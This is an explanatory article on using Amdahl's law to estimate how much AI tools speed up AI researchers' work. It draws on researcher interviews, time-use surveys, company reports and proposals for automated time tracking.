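# Amdahl's law and AI research: estimating overall speedup from how researchers spend their time

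## Amdahl's law and a researcher's working time

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. It comes from computer engineering, where it describes the limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program. People who study the automation of research use it to estimate how much AI speeds up a researcher's work overall. The result depends on how much of the researcher's time went to the tasks AI speeds up, and on what happens to the rest of their work. For example, if AI makes coding ten times faster and everything else takes as long as before, a researcher who spent half their time coding gets a little over 1.8 times faster overall.

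According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), research and development staff at leading AI companies now hand core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all of their coding. The paper also notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI therefore speeds up some parts of the job more than others, and estimating the overall speedup requires knowing what share of time each activity takes and how much AI speeds it up.

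### Where the law comes from

Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, made the argument at a computing conference in April 1967. Amdahl (1967) defended the single fast processor against a decade of predictions that real advances would come only from connecting many computers. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went to data management housekeeping, that this fraction had hardly changed in ten years, and that the housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the overhead but would very probably not cut it to a third. He put the upper limit on throughput at five to seven times the sequential rate.

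That range can be reconstructed from a job of 100 units, 40 of them housekeeping. Halving the housekeeping and reducing the other 60 units to zero leaves 20 units, a fivefold speedup. Cutting the housekeeping to a third of its original time instead leaves about 13 units, a speedup of 7.5.

Amdahl's paper contains no equation. Végh (2017), in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, credits the formula to Amdahl's successors and blames them for the misconception that the law applies only to software and that its fraction counts instructions. Végh says the law applies to any activity that people or machines can partly do in parallel, even one unrelated to computers, and that the fraction must be a fraction of time. Both points matter for applying the law to a person's working week.

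### Adding up the times

The derivation needs only addition, as Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, sets it out for processors. Let a piece of work take one unit of time without AI. A fraction p of that unit goes to coding and 1 − p to everything else. Suppose AI makes coding g times faster and leaves the rest alone. Coding now takes p/g, the rest still takes 1 − p, and dividing the old time by the new time gives

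speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/g)

Here p is the *time share*, the fraction of a researcher's working time that an activity took before AI tools came into use. The *task speedup*, g, is how many times faster the researcher does the activity with AI than without it.

The task speedup, g, has to be calculated using all the human time the activity still takes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to people who work with AI agents and divides their remaining effort into specifying what they want, verifying the output, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces that an agent can handle. If an agent takes one minute to write a program that would have taken an hour by hand, and the researcher then spends 14 minutes checking it, the task takes 15 minutes and g is 4, not 60.

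If p = 0.5 and g = 10, the half of the time that went to coding shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, the other half stays at 0.5, and the total falls to 0.55. The speedup is 1/0.55, or about 1.82. The one-half share is a guess. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses it for coding because it is roughly the median of what the people he asks find reasonable, and he stresses that he is uncertain about it.

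Further improvements to coding tools add little. At g = 100 the speedup is 1.98, and it stays below 2 for any value of g. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) describes the same limit for computers, where a program that runs half sequentially can at most double in speed, whatever resources go to the other half. Doubling the speed of the non-coding half, with coding still ten times faster, would raise the overall speedup from 1.82 to 3.33.

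The *unaccelerated remainder*, r, is the share of pre-AI working time spent on activities that AI does not speed up. The *ceiling*, 1/r, is the largest possible overall multiplier, reached when all other activities take no time. In the two-activity case, r is 1 − p, so the ceiling is 1/(1 − p).

Végh rearranges the formula to calculate the share p from a measured overall speedup S: p = g/(g − 1) × (S − 1)/S. If a researcher's coding became ten times faster (g = 10) but the whole job became only 1.5 times faster (S = 1.5), coding must have taken 37% of the time beforehand. If the researcher's old time sheets show 60%, either one of the measurements is wrong or the job does not fit the formula.

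For a job with many activities, each with its own time share p_i and task speedup g_i, the times add up in the same way. The shares sum to one, and

speedup = 1 / Σ(p_i / g_i)

An activity that AI doesn't affect has g = 1, and one that AI slows down has a g below 1. The overall speedup is a weighted harmonic mean of the task speedups, which is much closer to the small values than an ordinary average is. If a researcher splits their time equally between two activities with speedups of 1 and 10, the formula gives 1.82, while the ordinary average is 5.5. Using the ordinary average therefore overstates the overall speedup, often by a lot.

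Even a small share of work that AI barely speeds up matters once the other speedups are large. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, imagines AI research as 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the workload. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and of little help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can accelerate at most a hundredfold. This limit doesn't constrain a forecast that progress will double in speed, but it seriously constrains forecasts with multipliers in the hundreds or thousands, which the post criticized.

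### Six activities

To use the formula, one has to divide the job into parts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research as a pipeline that runs from generating and prioritising ideas through designing and running experiments to analysing the results. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the work more coarsely into engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (which experiments to run, what the results mean, what to try next). Both sources divide the work by the role each part plays in the research, but a calculation about hours is easier if the parts match how researchers spend their time. Six activities account for most of a machine learning researcher's week: coding, debugging, waiting on runs, analysis, reading and meetings.

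*Coding* is writing the programs that define a model, prepare its data, launch its training and score its results. *Debugging* is finding out why a program crashes or, often harder, why it runs to the end but produces a bad model. *Waiting on runs* is the time when an experiment is running and the researcher needs its result before taking the next step. It includes watching large runs for signs of failure. *Analysis* is plotting and comparing results and working out what they imply for the next experiment. *Reading* covers papers, colleagues' write-ups and other people's code. *Meetings* cover planning, supervision, discussing results and agreeing on who uses the shared computers.

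The list omits having ideas, the first step in Chan and colleagues' pipeline. Researchers get ideas while they read, look at results or talk to each other, and they usually log that time as reading or talking. The omission doesn't change the total hours, but we should be cautious about using hours to measure how much an activity matters.

Unlike the other five, waiting on runs hardly depends on the researcher's own speed. Faster coding starts an experiment sooner but doesn't shorten it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes the long wait to learn whether an algorithmic improvement made a model better among the real-world bottlenecks that benchmark scores leave out.

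The division of working time is also unlikely to stay the same. Chan and colleagues suggest that as AI takes over more of the pipeline, people may spend more time verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly, a task that took up little of their time before AI. They recommend that companies track how their researchers spend their time, and that outside organisations build software for doing so.

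### What the formula takes for granted

Liang describes Amdahl's law as "ultimately just algebra on the definition of 'serial fraction'". The algebra is correct, but it is much less certain that research meets the conditions for using it. The doubts concern the mix of activities, their order in time and the use of time as a weight.

The formula compares the same work before and after a speedup, so it assumes a fixed mix of activities. Gustafson challenged this assumption with results from Sandia National Laboratories. Three simulations with a serial fraction of 0.4% to 0.8% ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on a machine with 1,024 processors, whereas Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson explained that people with bigger machines run bigger problems, and nearly all of the added work falls in the parallel part. He therefore held the running time constant, measured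 the serial and parallel shares on the parallel machine, and asked how long a single processor would have needed for the larger job.

For research, this means starting from the week of someone who already has AI. Suppose they spend half the week coding, ten times faster than by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 weeks. The speedup is now 5.5, although the same half share and tenfold gain gave 1.82 before. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) shows that the two formulas agree once the share is adjusted. Producing that much code by hand would have filled 91% of the 5.5 weeks, and Amdahl's formula with p = 0.91 and g = 10 also gives 5.5. A time share recorded after AI tools arrived therefore cannot be used directly as p in Amdahl's formula.

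The researcher has not necessarily become 5.5 times as useful. In a survey on AI use at work, METR (2026) distinguished *speed uplift*, which is how much faster people do the tasks they now do, from *value uplift*, which is how much more valuable their total work is. Speed uplift can exceed value uplift because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly and that nobody would otherwise have thought worth the time. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives the same reason for doubting that a tenfold time saving on AI-assisted tasks means ten times the value. How far additional code can make up for a shortage of other work depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero for Amdahl's fixed mix.

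Applying Amdahl's law this way assumes that activities happen one after another. A researcher who reads papers while a model trains is doing two of the six activities at once, so speeding up the reading may save no time. Working hours also differ from *project calendar time*, the days from a project's start to its result, including time when nobody is working on it. If a project spends most of its weeks in a queue for machines, a tool can save a researcher ten hours but bring the result forward by only an afternoon.

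Using time as the weight assumes that an hour saved is worth the same wherever it comes from, and that AI helps only by saving hours. The forecast *AI 2027* contains a counterexample, which *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* quotes and disputes. In it, an AI is superhuman at choosing experiments but does nothing to speed up their implementation, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law then limits the speedup to 2, but if the AI picks much better experiments, each hour of implementation yields more, and progress could more than double. The post replies that research involves many different activities, that overall progress is not simply the product of progress in each, and that some bottlenecks will be hard to work around. *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's*, by the same author, acknowledges that the post misunderstood parts of the forecast's model,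 in particular what it meant by a "superhuman AI researcher", but still finds the very high speedup factors hard to accept. The counterexample seems sound. It shows that the ceiling applies to time saved on a given set of experiments, but not how much better the choice of experiments could become.

### One researcher and research as a whole

*Researcher uplift*, U, is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total effective output, as if the person did every activity that much faster. When the assumptions above hold, the many-activity formula gives U. Kwa calls this serial researcher uplift to distinguish it from parallel uplift, which is how many times more researchers it would take to match the benefit of AI. The two differ because twice as many people can run twice as many separate projects, but they cannot halve the time taken by a chain of experiments in which each step depends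 on the result of the last.

*Overall research speedup* is the factor by which AI raises the pace of research progress. It depends on computing power as well as on people, so a laboratory that made every researcher 1.82 times as productive without buying more chips than planned should expect its research to speed up by a factor of less than 1.82. The gap may be wide. Kwa guesses that the overall pace at Anthropic would double only if its researchers became around 3.5 times as productive.

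## What AI researchers say in interviews about where their time goes

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives probably the most detailed published account of how AI researchers divide their working time. It draws on eight interviews that Owen conducted for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, with funding from the UK's AI Safety Institute. All eight participants said coding and debugging take a lot of time. Forming hypotheses seemed to take little, although six participants stressed how much depends on it.

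Owen published his interviews in August 2024, before researchers widely used coding agents, which write, run and correct code over many steps on their own. His participants had chatbots and code-completion tools such as Copilot. The early date is an advantage for Amdahl's law, because the time share p describes the working week before AI tools, but the interviews cannot show how researchers spend their time now.

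### Eight interviews and six task areas

Owen looked for interviewees who had published at leading conferences or had similar experience. Four had worked on large language models at frontier companies or on leading open-source models. The others worked on improving models after training, new architectures and algorithms, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Three were or had recently been at large industry labs, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Two described their jobs as mainly management.

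Each interview lasted an hour. Owen asked participants to walk through a typical day and describe their main tasks, then to predict what AI would automate within five years. The longest part covered two test tasks for AI agents, implementing a well-defined experiment and fixing an error. Owen asked how much of their time participants would save if an AI could do such tasks. His script has no question about how many hours each activity takes, so the percentages he reports come from answers about what a hypothetical agent could take over.

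Owen sorted the descriptions into six task areas. The table matches them with the six activities of a researcher's week.

| Owen's task area | What it includes | Closest activities | What participants said about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | Choosing a direction, planning experiments | No direct match; partly reading and meetings | Crucial, but little dedicated time |
| Designing experiments | Writing prototypes, making code more efficient, debugging | Coding, debugging | Time-consuming, according to all eight |
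| Running experiments | Allocating computing power, launching and monitoring runs | Waiting on runs, some coding | Laborious at large scale, hardly worth mentioning at small scale |
| Analysing results | Checking results against hypotheses, finding causes | Analysis | No amounts |
| Communication | Messages and talks with colleagues, papers, documentation | Meetings | Important to six participants, no amounts |
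| Studying other work | Papers, talks, other people's code | Reading | Mostly early in a project, no amounts |

Owen uses "designing experiments" to mean turning a plan into working code, though the label is easy to misread as planning. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. They divide the work between research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprising results, and research engineers, who write the code, fix bugs, monitor runs and build datasets. When they fit Owen's areas to this division, they count designing experiments as scientists' work. But that area, which takes the most time, consists largely of the coding and debugging that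 their own list gives to engineers.

Toner and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research or data on what AI R&D consists of. In 2026, Chan and colleagues still roughly followed Owen's breakdown.

### Little time for ideas, a lot for code

The evidence that coming up with ideas takes little time is weaker than the evidence that coding takes a lot. Owen could not say how long planning takes because it overlaps with reading and designing experiments, but he inferred from participants' descriptions that any time spent on planning alone is short. Participants were much clearer about the importance of planning. One pointed out that a poor choice of topic at the start affects everything that follows.

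One participant expected to need about five rounds of debugging to implement a fairly complex training method. Another had spent at least a month coding different versions of a single model component. Coding takes this long partly because it is iterative. When researchers find a bug or an odd result, they guess at a cause, test the guess and look at the outcome, so a day of debugging can also involve forming hypotheses and analyzing results.

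Large experiments take more of researchers' time to run than small ones. One participant kept a large spreadsheet of planned training jobs and when each should run, and another described watching over training runs as very labour-intensive. Participants who worked on small experiments barely mentioned these tasks. Running experiments may therefore take almost none of one researcher's time but a substantial share of another's at the same company.

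Owen's two accounts differ on how central engineering remains as researchers become more senior. The full report says engineering was a core part of the work "in most cases", and that more senior participants spent less time on it as they moved towards managing others. His shorter account, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), says it was a core part in all cases, even as people became more senior. The full report's more cautious wording seems safer, particularly since two of the eight participants were mainly managers. One participant said that people in AI who don't do engineering themselves almost always manage people who do. Faster coding may therefore save a senior researcher few hours directly but many hours across the team.

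Researchers who write online about their own work suggest why technical faults persist with experience. A beginner may lose days to installing the software that runs programs on graphics chips, while an experienced researcher loses them to a deadlock in code that spreads training across many machines, or to a numerical error that ruins a run halfway through. Experienced researchers finish bigger projects, but as long as the research is new, fixing things still takes up most of their time. Handing the repairs to someone else is hard because explaining the context takes so much effort. These researchers give impressions rather than counts of hours, but their accounts agree with what Owen heard.

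### What the percentages are percentages of

One of Owen's participants said that an agent able to implement and run well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their total working time. The example task was to change a language model's attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to each other, to a "sparse" version that computes fewer of those relations, then train the model further and report its performance. The 60% therefore includes some running and reporting as well as coding, and excludes coding too open-ended for the agent. This participant had spent at least a month implementing versions of attention, so the figure may be too high for other researchers.

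Another participant estimated that debugging takes about 70% of the time spent coding, if everything after the code first fails counts as debugging. For someone who spends half the week coding, this means 35% of the week on debugging and 15% on writing code. Treating the 70% as a share of the whole week would double the estimate of debugging time. The other participants were reluctant to estimate how much time debugging takes.

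One participant gave a much lower estimate, saying that implementing well-defined experiments takes "hours or days in a multi-month project". As a share of project length, three days out of three months (about 65 working days) is just under 5%. That doesn't mean this person rarely codes. They considered the example task too simple, and said the hard bugs are the ones where the code runs without an error message but gives wrong results.

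The 60% and the 5% are answers to the same question, and the gap probably reflects how much of each person's coding counts as well defined. Broadly, five participants were closer to the high answer and three to the low one. As values of p, the two answers would give speedup ceilings of 2.5 and about 1.05.

A fourth participant thought that an AI assistant working alongside a person could raise productivity by 20 to 50% at most. A 50% gain would mean the same work takes a third less time. Owen also writes that agents able to do both test tasks might automate half of researchers' current working hours. He inferred this figure from some participants' descriptions, and it is not an average.

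### What eight people can and cannot tell us

Owen calls the estimates approximate and speculative, and recommends measuring time use with screen recording or similar methods. Interviews with eight people can show a range of experiences, but the average of their estimates would mean little, because replacing one graduate student with an engineer from a large lab could change it considerably. Owen also found some of the interviewees through professional connections and referrals, so they are not a random sample.

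Recall also introduces errors, since people probably remember a month of difficult implementation better than the same number of hours scattered over messages and short meetings. The categories overlap too. An hour spent reading a colleague's code to find a bug could count as reading, debugging or analysis. None of the quoted participants says how much time they spend waiting for results, perhaps because Owen asked about tasks and waiting hardly feels like one.

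Even accurate estimates of researchers' hours might predict the effect of automation poorly. Following a point that one participant emphasised, Owen warns that the effect could vary greatly between research tasks, and that the overall impact might be much greater or smaller than an estimate of working hours suggests. He adds that it's unclear how automating tasks would translate into faster projects, because computing power may run short and more output on the tasks that matter today may bring diminishing returns.

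Two participants raised a more practical objection, that researchers need to know the details of their own implementation. One of them argued that when nobody has done something before, writing it yourself and keeping track of each decision is part of doing the research well. If so, a researcher who hands over the coding will have to spend some of the saved hours studying what the agent wrote. This seems a good reason to treat the 60% as an upper estimate of the time that person would save. The objection is less convincing for routine code, where the details rarely affect how anyone interprets the result.

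### Since coding agents arrived

By the time of the CSET workshop, participants were describing large gains on particular tasks. Toner and colleagues quote a successful machine learning researcher who said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company was using internal tools to generate around a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Unlike the first example, which is about time saved, the second is about extra work and may not have freed up any of the employee's time.

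The closest successor to Owen's interviews is *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), for which the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to delegate tasks to AI that were easy to check, self-contained or boring, and to keep high-level thinking and design for themselves. One person estimated that their work had shifted by 70% or more from writing new code to reviewing and revising code. This figure describes a change in one person's role and is unrelated to the 70% of coding time that Owen's participant attributed to debugging.

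People reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of task and producing considerably more. Their answers on time varied widely, however, and some spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude. They said they had to clean up its code or understand code they hadn't written, and some said they now persisted with problems they would once have abandoned. Others worried that they were missing what they used to learn from debugging hard problems by hand, which had taught them how the whole system worked. Owen's participant had raised a similar objection a year earlier.

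One Anthropic employee said that 80 to 90% of their questions now went to Claude instead of colleagues, but about half of those interviewed reported no change in how their team worked together. Anthropic could not tell whether the time saved went into more engineering, other work, checking Claude's output or activities outside work.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* can't show how staff divided their week, because it did not ask what share of their time each task took. It asked what percentage of their work involved AI, and whether AI increased or decreased the time they spent on each of 11 kinds of task, from debugging to documentation. The list leaves out meetings and waiting for experiments. Answers to the first question average 59%, but that figure covers all work that involves Claude in some way, so it can't be used as the share of time spent coding. The interviews are also limited,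 because Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded. The survey answers were not anonymous, so employees may have overstated how much their company's product helped.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of them current or former staff of frontier AI companies. The group was larger than Owen's eight or the five whom Leibowich and colleagues had interviewed about bottlenecks, but the questions were about the course of automation, its risks and how to govern it. Nobody gave a breakdown of their week, though one participant called human time a key constraint on progress. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, as Owen's participants had, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended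 AI research?* (2026) gives this distinction some experimental support. The agents it tested handled the engineering without human help, but they made only small changes to failing approaches instead of rethinking them.

Agents have since taken on far more of the coding. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, and that Claude writes over 90% of the code Anthropic merges. People still set the higher-level direction. Compared with 2024, researchers therefore very likely spend a smaller share of their time writing code and a larger share instructing agents and checking their work, but none of these interviews gives a current figure for either share. The 5.7 agent workdays also don't mean 5.7 days of human work saved, since agents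 may repeat each other's work or take on extra tasks.

Pistillo and colleagues also quote Anthropic's statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. This differs from 2024, when researchers described watching over their training runs, and it suggests that human attention now limits how much work the agents get through. But the 80% is a share of the sessions' time, so a person who leaves ten sessions open while working on one could produce a similar figure without being overworked.

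## What time-use surveys and activity records show

Several surveys have asked people who build machine learning models how they divide their time on a project. Most respondents seem to have been applying known methods to business or scientific data rather than developing new ones. They spent about 14 to 20% of their project time building the model, and roughly two to three times as long collecting and preparing the data. METR asked a similar question of 349 technical workers closer to frontier research between February and April 2026, but did not analyse these answers in the report it published that May.

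### Surveys of people who apply machine learning

Practitioners have long believed that most of the effort in a machine learning project comes before and after the modelling. Munson found little published data behind this belief and ran a survey to test it, reported in *A Study on the Importance of and Time Spent on Different Modeling Steps*. Between February 2010 and January 2011, 57 people responded, from fields including medicine, finance and robot control. Each chose one system they had worked on and estimated the percentage of time that they and their collaborators spent on each of six steps.

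Munson also reprints two earlier results, from a poll by the data mining newsletter KDnuggets and a survey by Rexer Analytics. Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, later ran a much larger survey. Business Over Broadway's *How do Data Professionals Spend their Time on Data Science Projects?* summarises it.

| Survey | People and date | Method | Categories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
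| KDnuggets | 187 data miners, October 2003 | Poll with five answer bands | Data cleaning and preparation only | 64% chose the bands above 60% of project time |
| Rexer Analytics | 265 data miners, before 2011 | Survey | Five tasks | Accessing and preparing data 36%, understanding the business problem 20%, generating models 20%, reports and presentations 15%, scoring and deploying 9% |
| Munson | 57 practitioners, 2010–11 | Recalled shares of one project | Six steps | Medians: collecting data 20%, preparing data 20%, learning the model 14%, the other three steps 10% each |
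| Kaggle | Over 23,000 data professionals, reported in 2019 | Survey | Seven activities | Gathering and cleaning data about 40%, building and selecting models 20%, finding and communicating insights 11%, putting models into production 9% |
| METR | 349 technical workers, February–April 2026 | Survey | Working time by activity | Not analysed in the May 2026 report |

The 14% is a median, and few projects looked like the median project. Only four of Munson's 57 respondents reported a project whose longest and shortest steps were within 15 percentage points of each other. Usually one or two steps took much of the time and another took 5% or less.

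Using medians also causes a problem for Amdahl's law, because the formula needs shares that sum to 100% and Munson's six medians sum to 84%. Averages would work better. Suppose AI makes coding ten times faster, and two projects of equal length are 90% and 10% coding. The first now takes 0.19 of its old time and the second 0.91, so together they go 2/1.10, or about 1.82, times faster. The formula gives the same answer for the average share of 50%. But the first project alone became 5.3 times faster and the second 1.1 times. A company can therefore use an average share to estimate how many hours it would save across many projects of similar length, but not how much any single researcher would gain.

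Munson had to rescale nine responses because they did not add up to 100%. Eight needed only small corrections. The ninth added up to 27%, because that person spent the rest of their time on work outside the survey's six steps, such as project planning, finding a good learning algorithm and publishing results. Researchers do this work too, so this respondent may have been one of the most like a researcher. If a step took 14% of that person's time after rescaling, it took less than 4% of the whole project.

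### Why researchers' weeks differ

Munson distinguishes practitioners, who want a result in a particular domain, from researchers, who want algorithms that work on many tasks. Practitioners therefore spend much of their time getting and cleaning a particular organisation's data. A researcher testing a new training method can often reuse a standard dataset, and probably spends more of the week on the method.

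Munson sorted 299 papers from two leading conferences of 2009 by the modelling step they addressed, and found that learning algorithms were the most common topic by a wide margin. In the survey, 84% of respondents said the research community spent "lots" or "enormous" energy on how to learn a model. These results support the idea that researchers focus on different steps from the ones that take up practitioners' time. They don't show how researchers spend their hours, because someone can write a paper about an algorithm after spending most of the project preparing data and fixing code.

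The Kaggle survey breaks down responses by job title, which allows a rough check. Research scientists spent about 20% of their time cleaning data, compared with 23% for all respondents and 27% for data analysts. This is a smaller gap than one might expect between research and practice. But "research scientist" is a job title in many fields, and because the survey covered data professionals generally, probably few of the research scientists in it were training frontier models.

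Ordinary software developers are also imperfect stand-ins for AI researchers. For *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?*, Wan, Xia and colleagues interviewed 14 people who had worked on both machine learning and other software, then surveyed 342 practitioners in 26 countries. They found that machine learning projects need more preliminary experiments, more effort to collect test data, and longer detailed design with more iterations. Machine learning developers also have a less clear idea of how to reach a working result, find it much harder to plan their tasks accurately, and tend to talk to clients less often.

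These differences suggest how to adjust figures for ordinary developers. A machine learning researcher probably spends more time running experiments and interpreting results, and less time in meetings with clients. The size of the adjustment is unknown, because Wan and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with statements about the two kinds of work, not how many hours they spent on each. Their interviewees worked at three companies in Hangzhou, including Alibaba, and mostly had only a few years' experience of machine learning. Someone coordinating a training run across thousands of chips does a different job from both these interviewees and ordinary developers.

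The time share p must be measured from before researchers used coding agents. The KDnuggets, Rexer, Munson and Kaggle figures meet that condition, but they also predate most research on large language models. METR's respondents are closer to the right people doing the right kind of research, but they already used AI heavily. Half regularly used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and on average they had seven months' experience with such agents. When someone analyses their answers, the resulting time shares will describe a working week that AI has already changed.

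### METR's question about working time

METR's sample included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked them about the value and speed gains from AI, how they divided their working time between activities, and how they would rate their use of AI for each one. Its report concentrates on the gains and lists time allocation among the topics METR did not have the capacity to analyse.

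METR suggests checking people's claimed gains by estimating the plausible range of uplift from their time allocation and their use of AI in each activity. This would apply the many-activity form of Amdahl's law to each person. Someone who claims to work five times faster but spends half the week on activities where they hardly use AI has probably made a mistake, unless they have also changed which tasks they do. However, a rating of how much someone uses AI doesn't measure how much AI speeds up a task, so this method could expose impossible answers more easily than it could produce a reliable multiplier.

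The time allocations look unreliable. METR flagged respondents when even the lowest reading of their answers added up to at least 150% of their working time, and treated 300% as severe. Impossible allocations were by far the most common data problem in the survey. METR removed only ten of the 359 respondents, those whose answers had many problems, so some impossible allocations very likely remain among the other 349. Some people may have counted overlapping activities twice, for example by reporting an hour of reading during a training run under both headings. Others may have been tired, since many complained about the survey's length.

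The sample is another concern. METR recruited people from GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its staff's professional contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. An analysis of the 71 researchers alone would suit Amdahl's law better than the overall result, but it would still depend on who agreed to answer. METR would like to repeat the survey inside major AI companies.

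### What exists for each activity

The published categories don't match the six activities of a researcher's week well, so the estimated speedup depends heavily on which categories count as *coding*. Munson's "learning a model" covers posing the problem, choosing or designing an algorithm, and tuning its settings. Only part of that is writing code, and preparing data also involves programming. In Rexer's figures, which add up to 100%, counting only model generation as coding gives p = 0.20 and a ceiling of 1.25. Including data access and preparation gives p = 0.56 and a ceiling of about 2.3.

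None of the four older surveys has a separate category for debugging. Time spent fixing code is presumably counted under the steps in which the faults appeared. The only number comes from the interviews, where one researcher roughly estimated the share of coding time spent debugging.

Munson's figures exclude *waiting on runs* because the instructions told respondents to leave out computer time. That made sense for a study of human effort, but an estimate of how much AI could speed up research should include this time, which may be one of the largest parts of the work that AI doesn't accelerate. The other surveys have no category for it either, and the length of training runs would be a poor substitute because people work on other things meanwhile.

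The surveys cover *analysis* better. Munson's respondents spent a median of 10% of project time evaluating performance and another 10% studying the model, for example to find where its predictions become risky. In the Kaggle survey, finding insights and communicating them took 11%. A share of 10 to 20% therefore seems reasonable for practitioners. Researchers may need more, because they often choose their next experiment based on an unexpected result, but these surveys can't show how much more.

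There is no figure for *reading*. *Meetings* do not have their own category either, though some meeting time must be included in Rexer's 20% for understanding the business problem and 15% for reports and presentations. Both categories involve clients or managers who want an answer to a business question. A frontier researcher's meetings are more likely to be about results, plans and who gets the computers, so Rexer's percentages are a poor guide to how long those meetings take.

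### Recording time automatically

Better figures would probably have to come from records made during the work. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, at the AI governance organisation GovAI, listed 14 ways to track the automation of AI research. The eighth is software that logs how researchers spend their time, nicknamed "AI-powered Toggl" after a commercial time tracker. An AI system would sort what is on a researcher's screen into categories. The company would then report the average and median share of time in each category, and how these change.

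The suggested categories cover ordinary research and work with AI. Ordinary research includes writing and debugging code, designing experiments, running and monitoring them, analysing results, reading papers, and meetings. Work with AI consists of prompting or directing coding assistants, reviewing their output, and debugging their behaviour. Chan and colleagues would regard a shift of time from ordinary research to work with AI as strong evidence that AI was automating research.

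This grouping suits the proposal's purpose but makes the Amdahl calculation harder. The task speedup for coding has to include the time spent checking AI-written code, but the category "reviewing AI-generated outputs" combines code, analysis and summaries. If a researcher spends ten hours a week on such reviews, we can't tell how many of those hours went to code. The software would need to record what kind of output the person was reviewing. It would also need to separate writing code from debugging it, which the proposal combines.

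A company that starts tracking now could estimate p by combining the tracker with a staff survey, also proposed by Chan and colleagues, that asks how many hours a week AI saves on each kind of task. Suppose the tracker shows a researcher spending 10 hours of a 40-hour week on coding, and the researcher estimates that AI saves 20 hours of coding. Without AI, the same work would have taken 60 hours, 30 of them coding, so p is 0.5, the task speedup is 3, and the overall speedup is 60/40, or 1.5. The estimate of hours saved is the least reliable input, because people judge such savings badly. The method also assumes that the researcher would have done the same coding by hand.

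Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of time tracking as moderate. Someone still has to write the software and address employees' privacy, though they expect AI tools to make tracking much easier over time. Privacy seems the harder problem. Software that can distinguish debugging from reading needs access to the code and the paper, and it will also pick up private messages and unfinished ideas. Researchers who know their employer is watching may change how they work. Reporting only totals would limit what outsiders learn about an individual, but the software would still have to inspect that person's screen.

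Tracking would miss some work even if everyone accepted it. Chan and colleagues mention time spent thinking about a problem outside the office and the mental effort of reviewing AI output, which may be greater than the time it takes would suggest. Time shares can also change because a company has new priorities, and it is difficult to combine data from people who have different levels of skill or work on different kinds of problems. Waiting would also be hard to measure. If a researcher reads a paper while an experiment runs, the software would record the reading but not whether they chose to read or had nothing better to do.

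Companies might not publish the results. According to Toner and colleagues, public information on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Chan and colleagues consider time-allocation data only low to moderate in sensitivity. They place detailed breakdowns at the higher end of that range because these could reveal a company's strategy or weaknesses.

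A recent case suggests that companies may be more cautious than this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff for an assessment published in November 2026. Anthropic redacted much of the report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what was driving the company's speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A detailed record of which research activities now take less time would reveal some of the same information.

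### Task lists and the share that Claude leads

A list of tasks avoids the privacy problem because nobody has to watch researchers work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after O\*NET, a database that describes the tasks and skills in about 1,000 American jobs. Economists use O\*NET to study automation, but its descriptions are too broad for AI research. For example, it says computer and information research scientists analyse problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

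Epoch AI listed over sixty more specific tasks, drawn from existing literature and brainstorming, and grouped them into six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for example, includes monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and keeping models available to users. Epoch split a task when its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. It also made finer divisions among tasks that need research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

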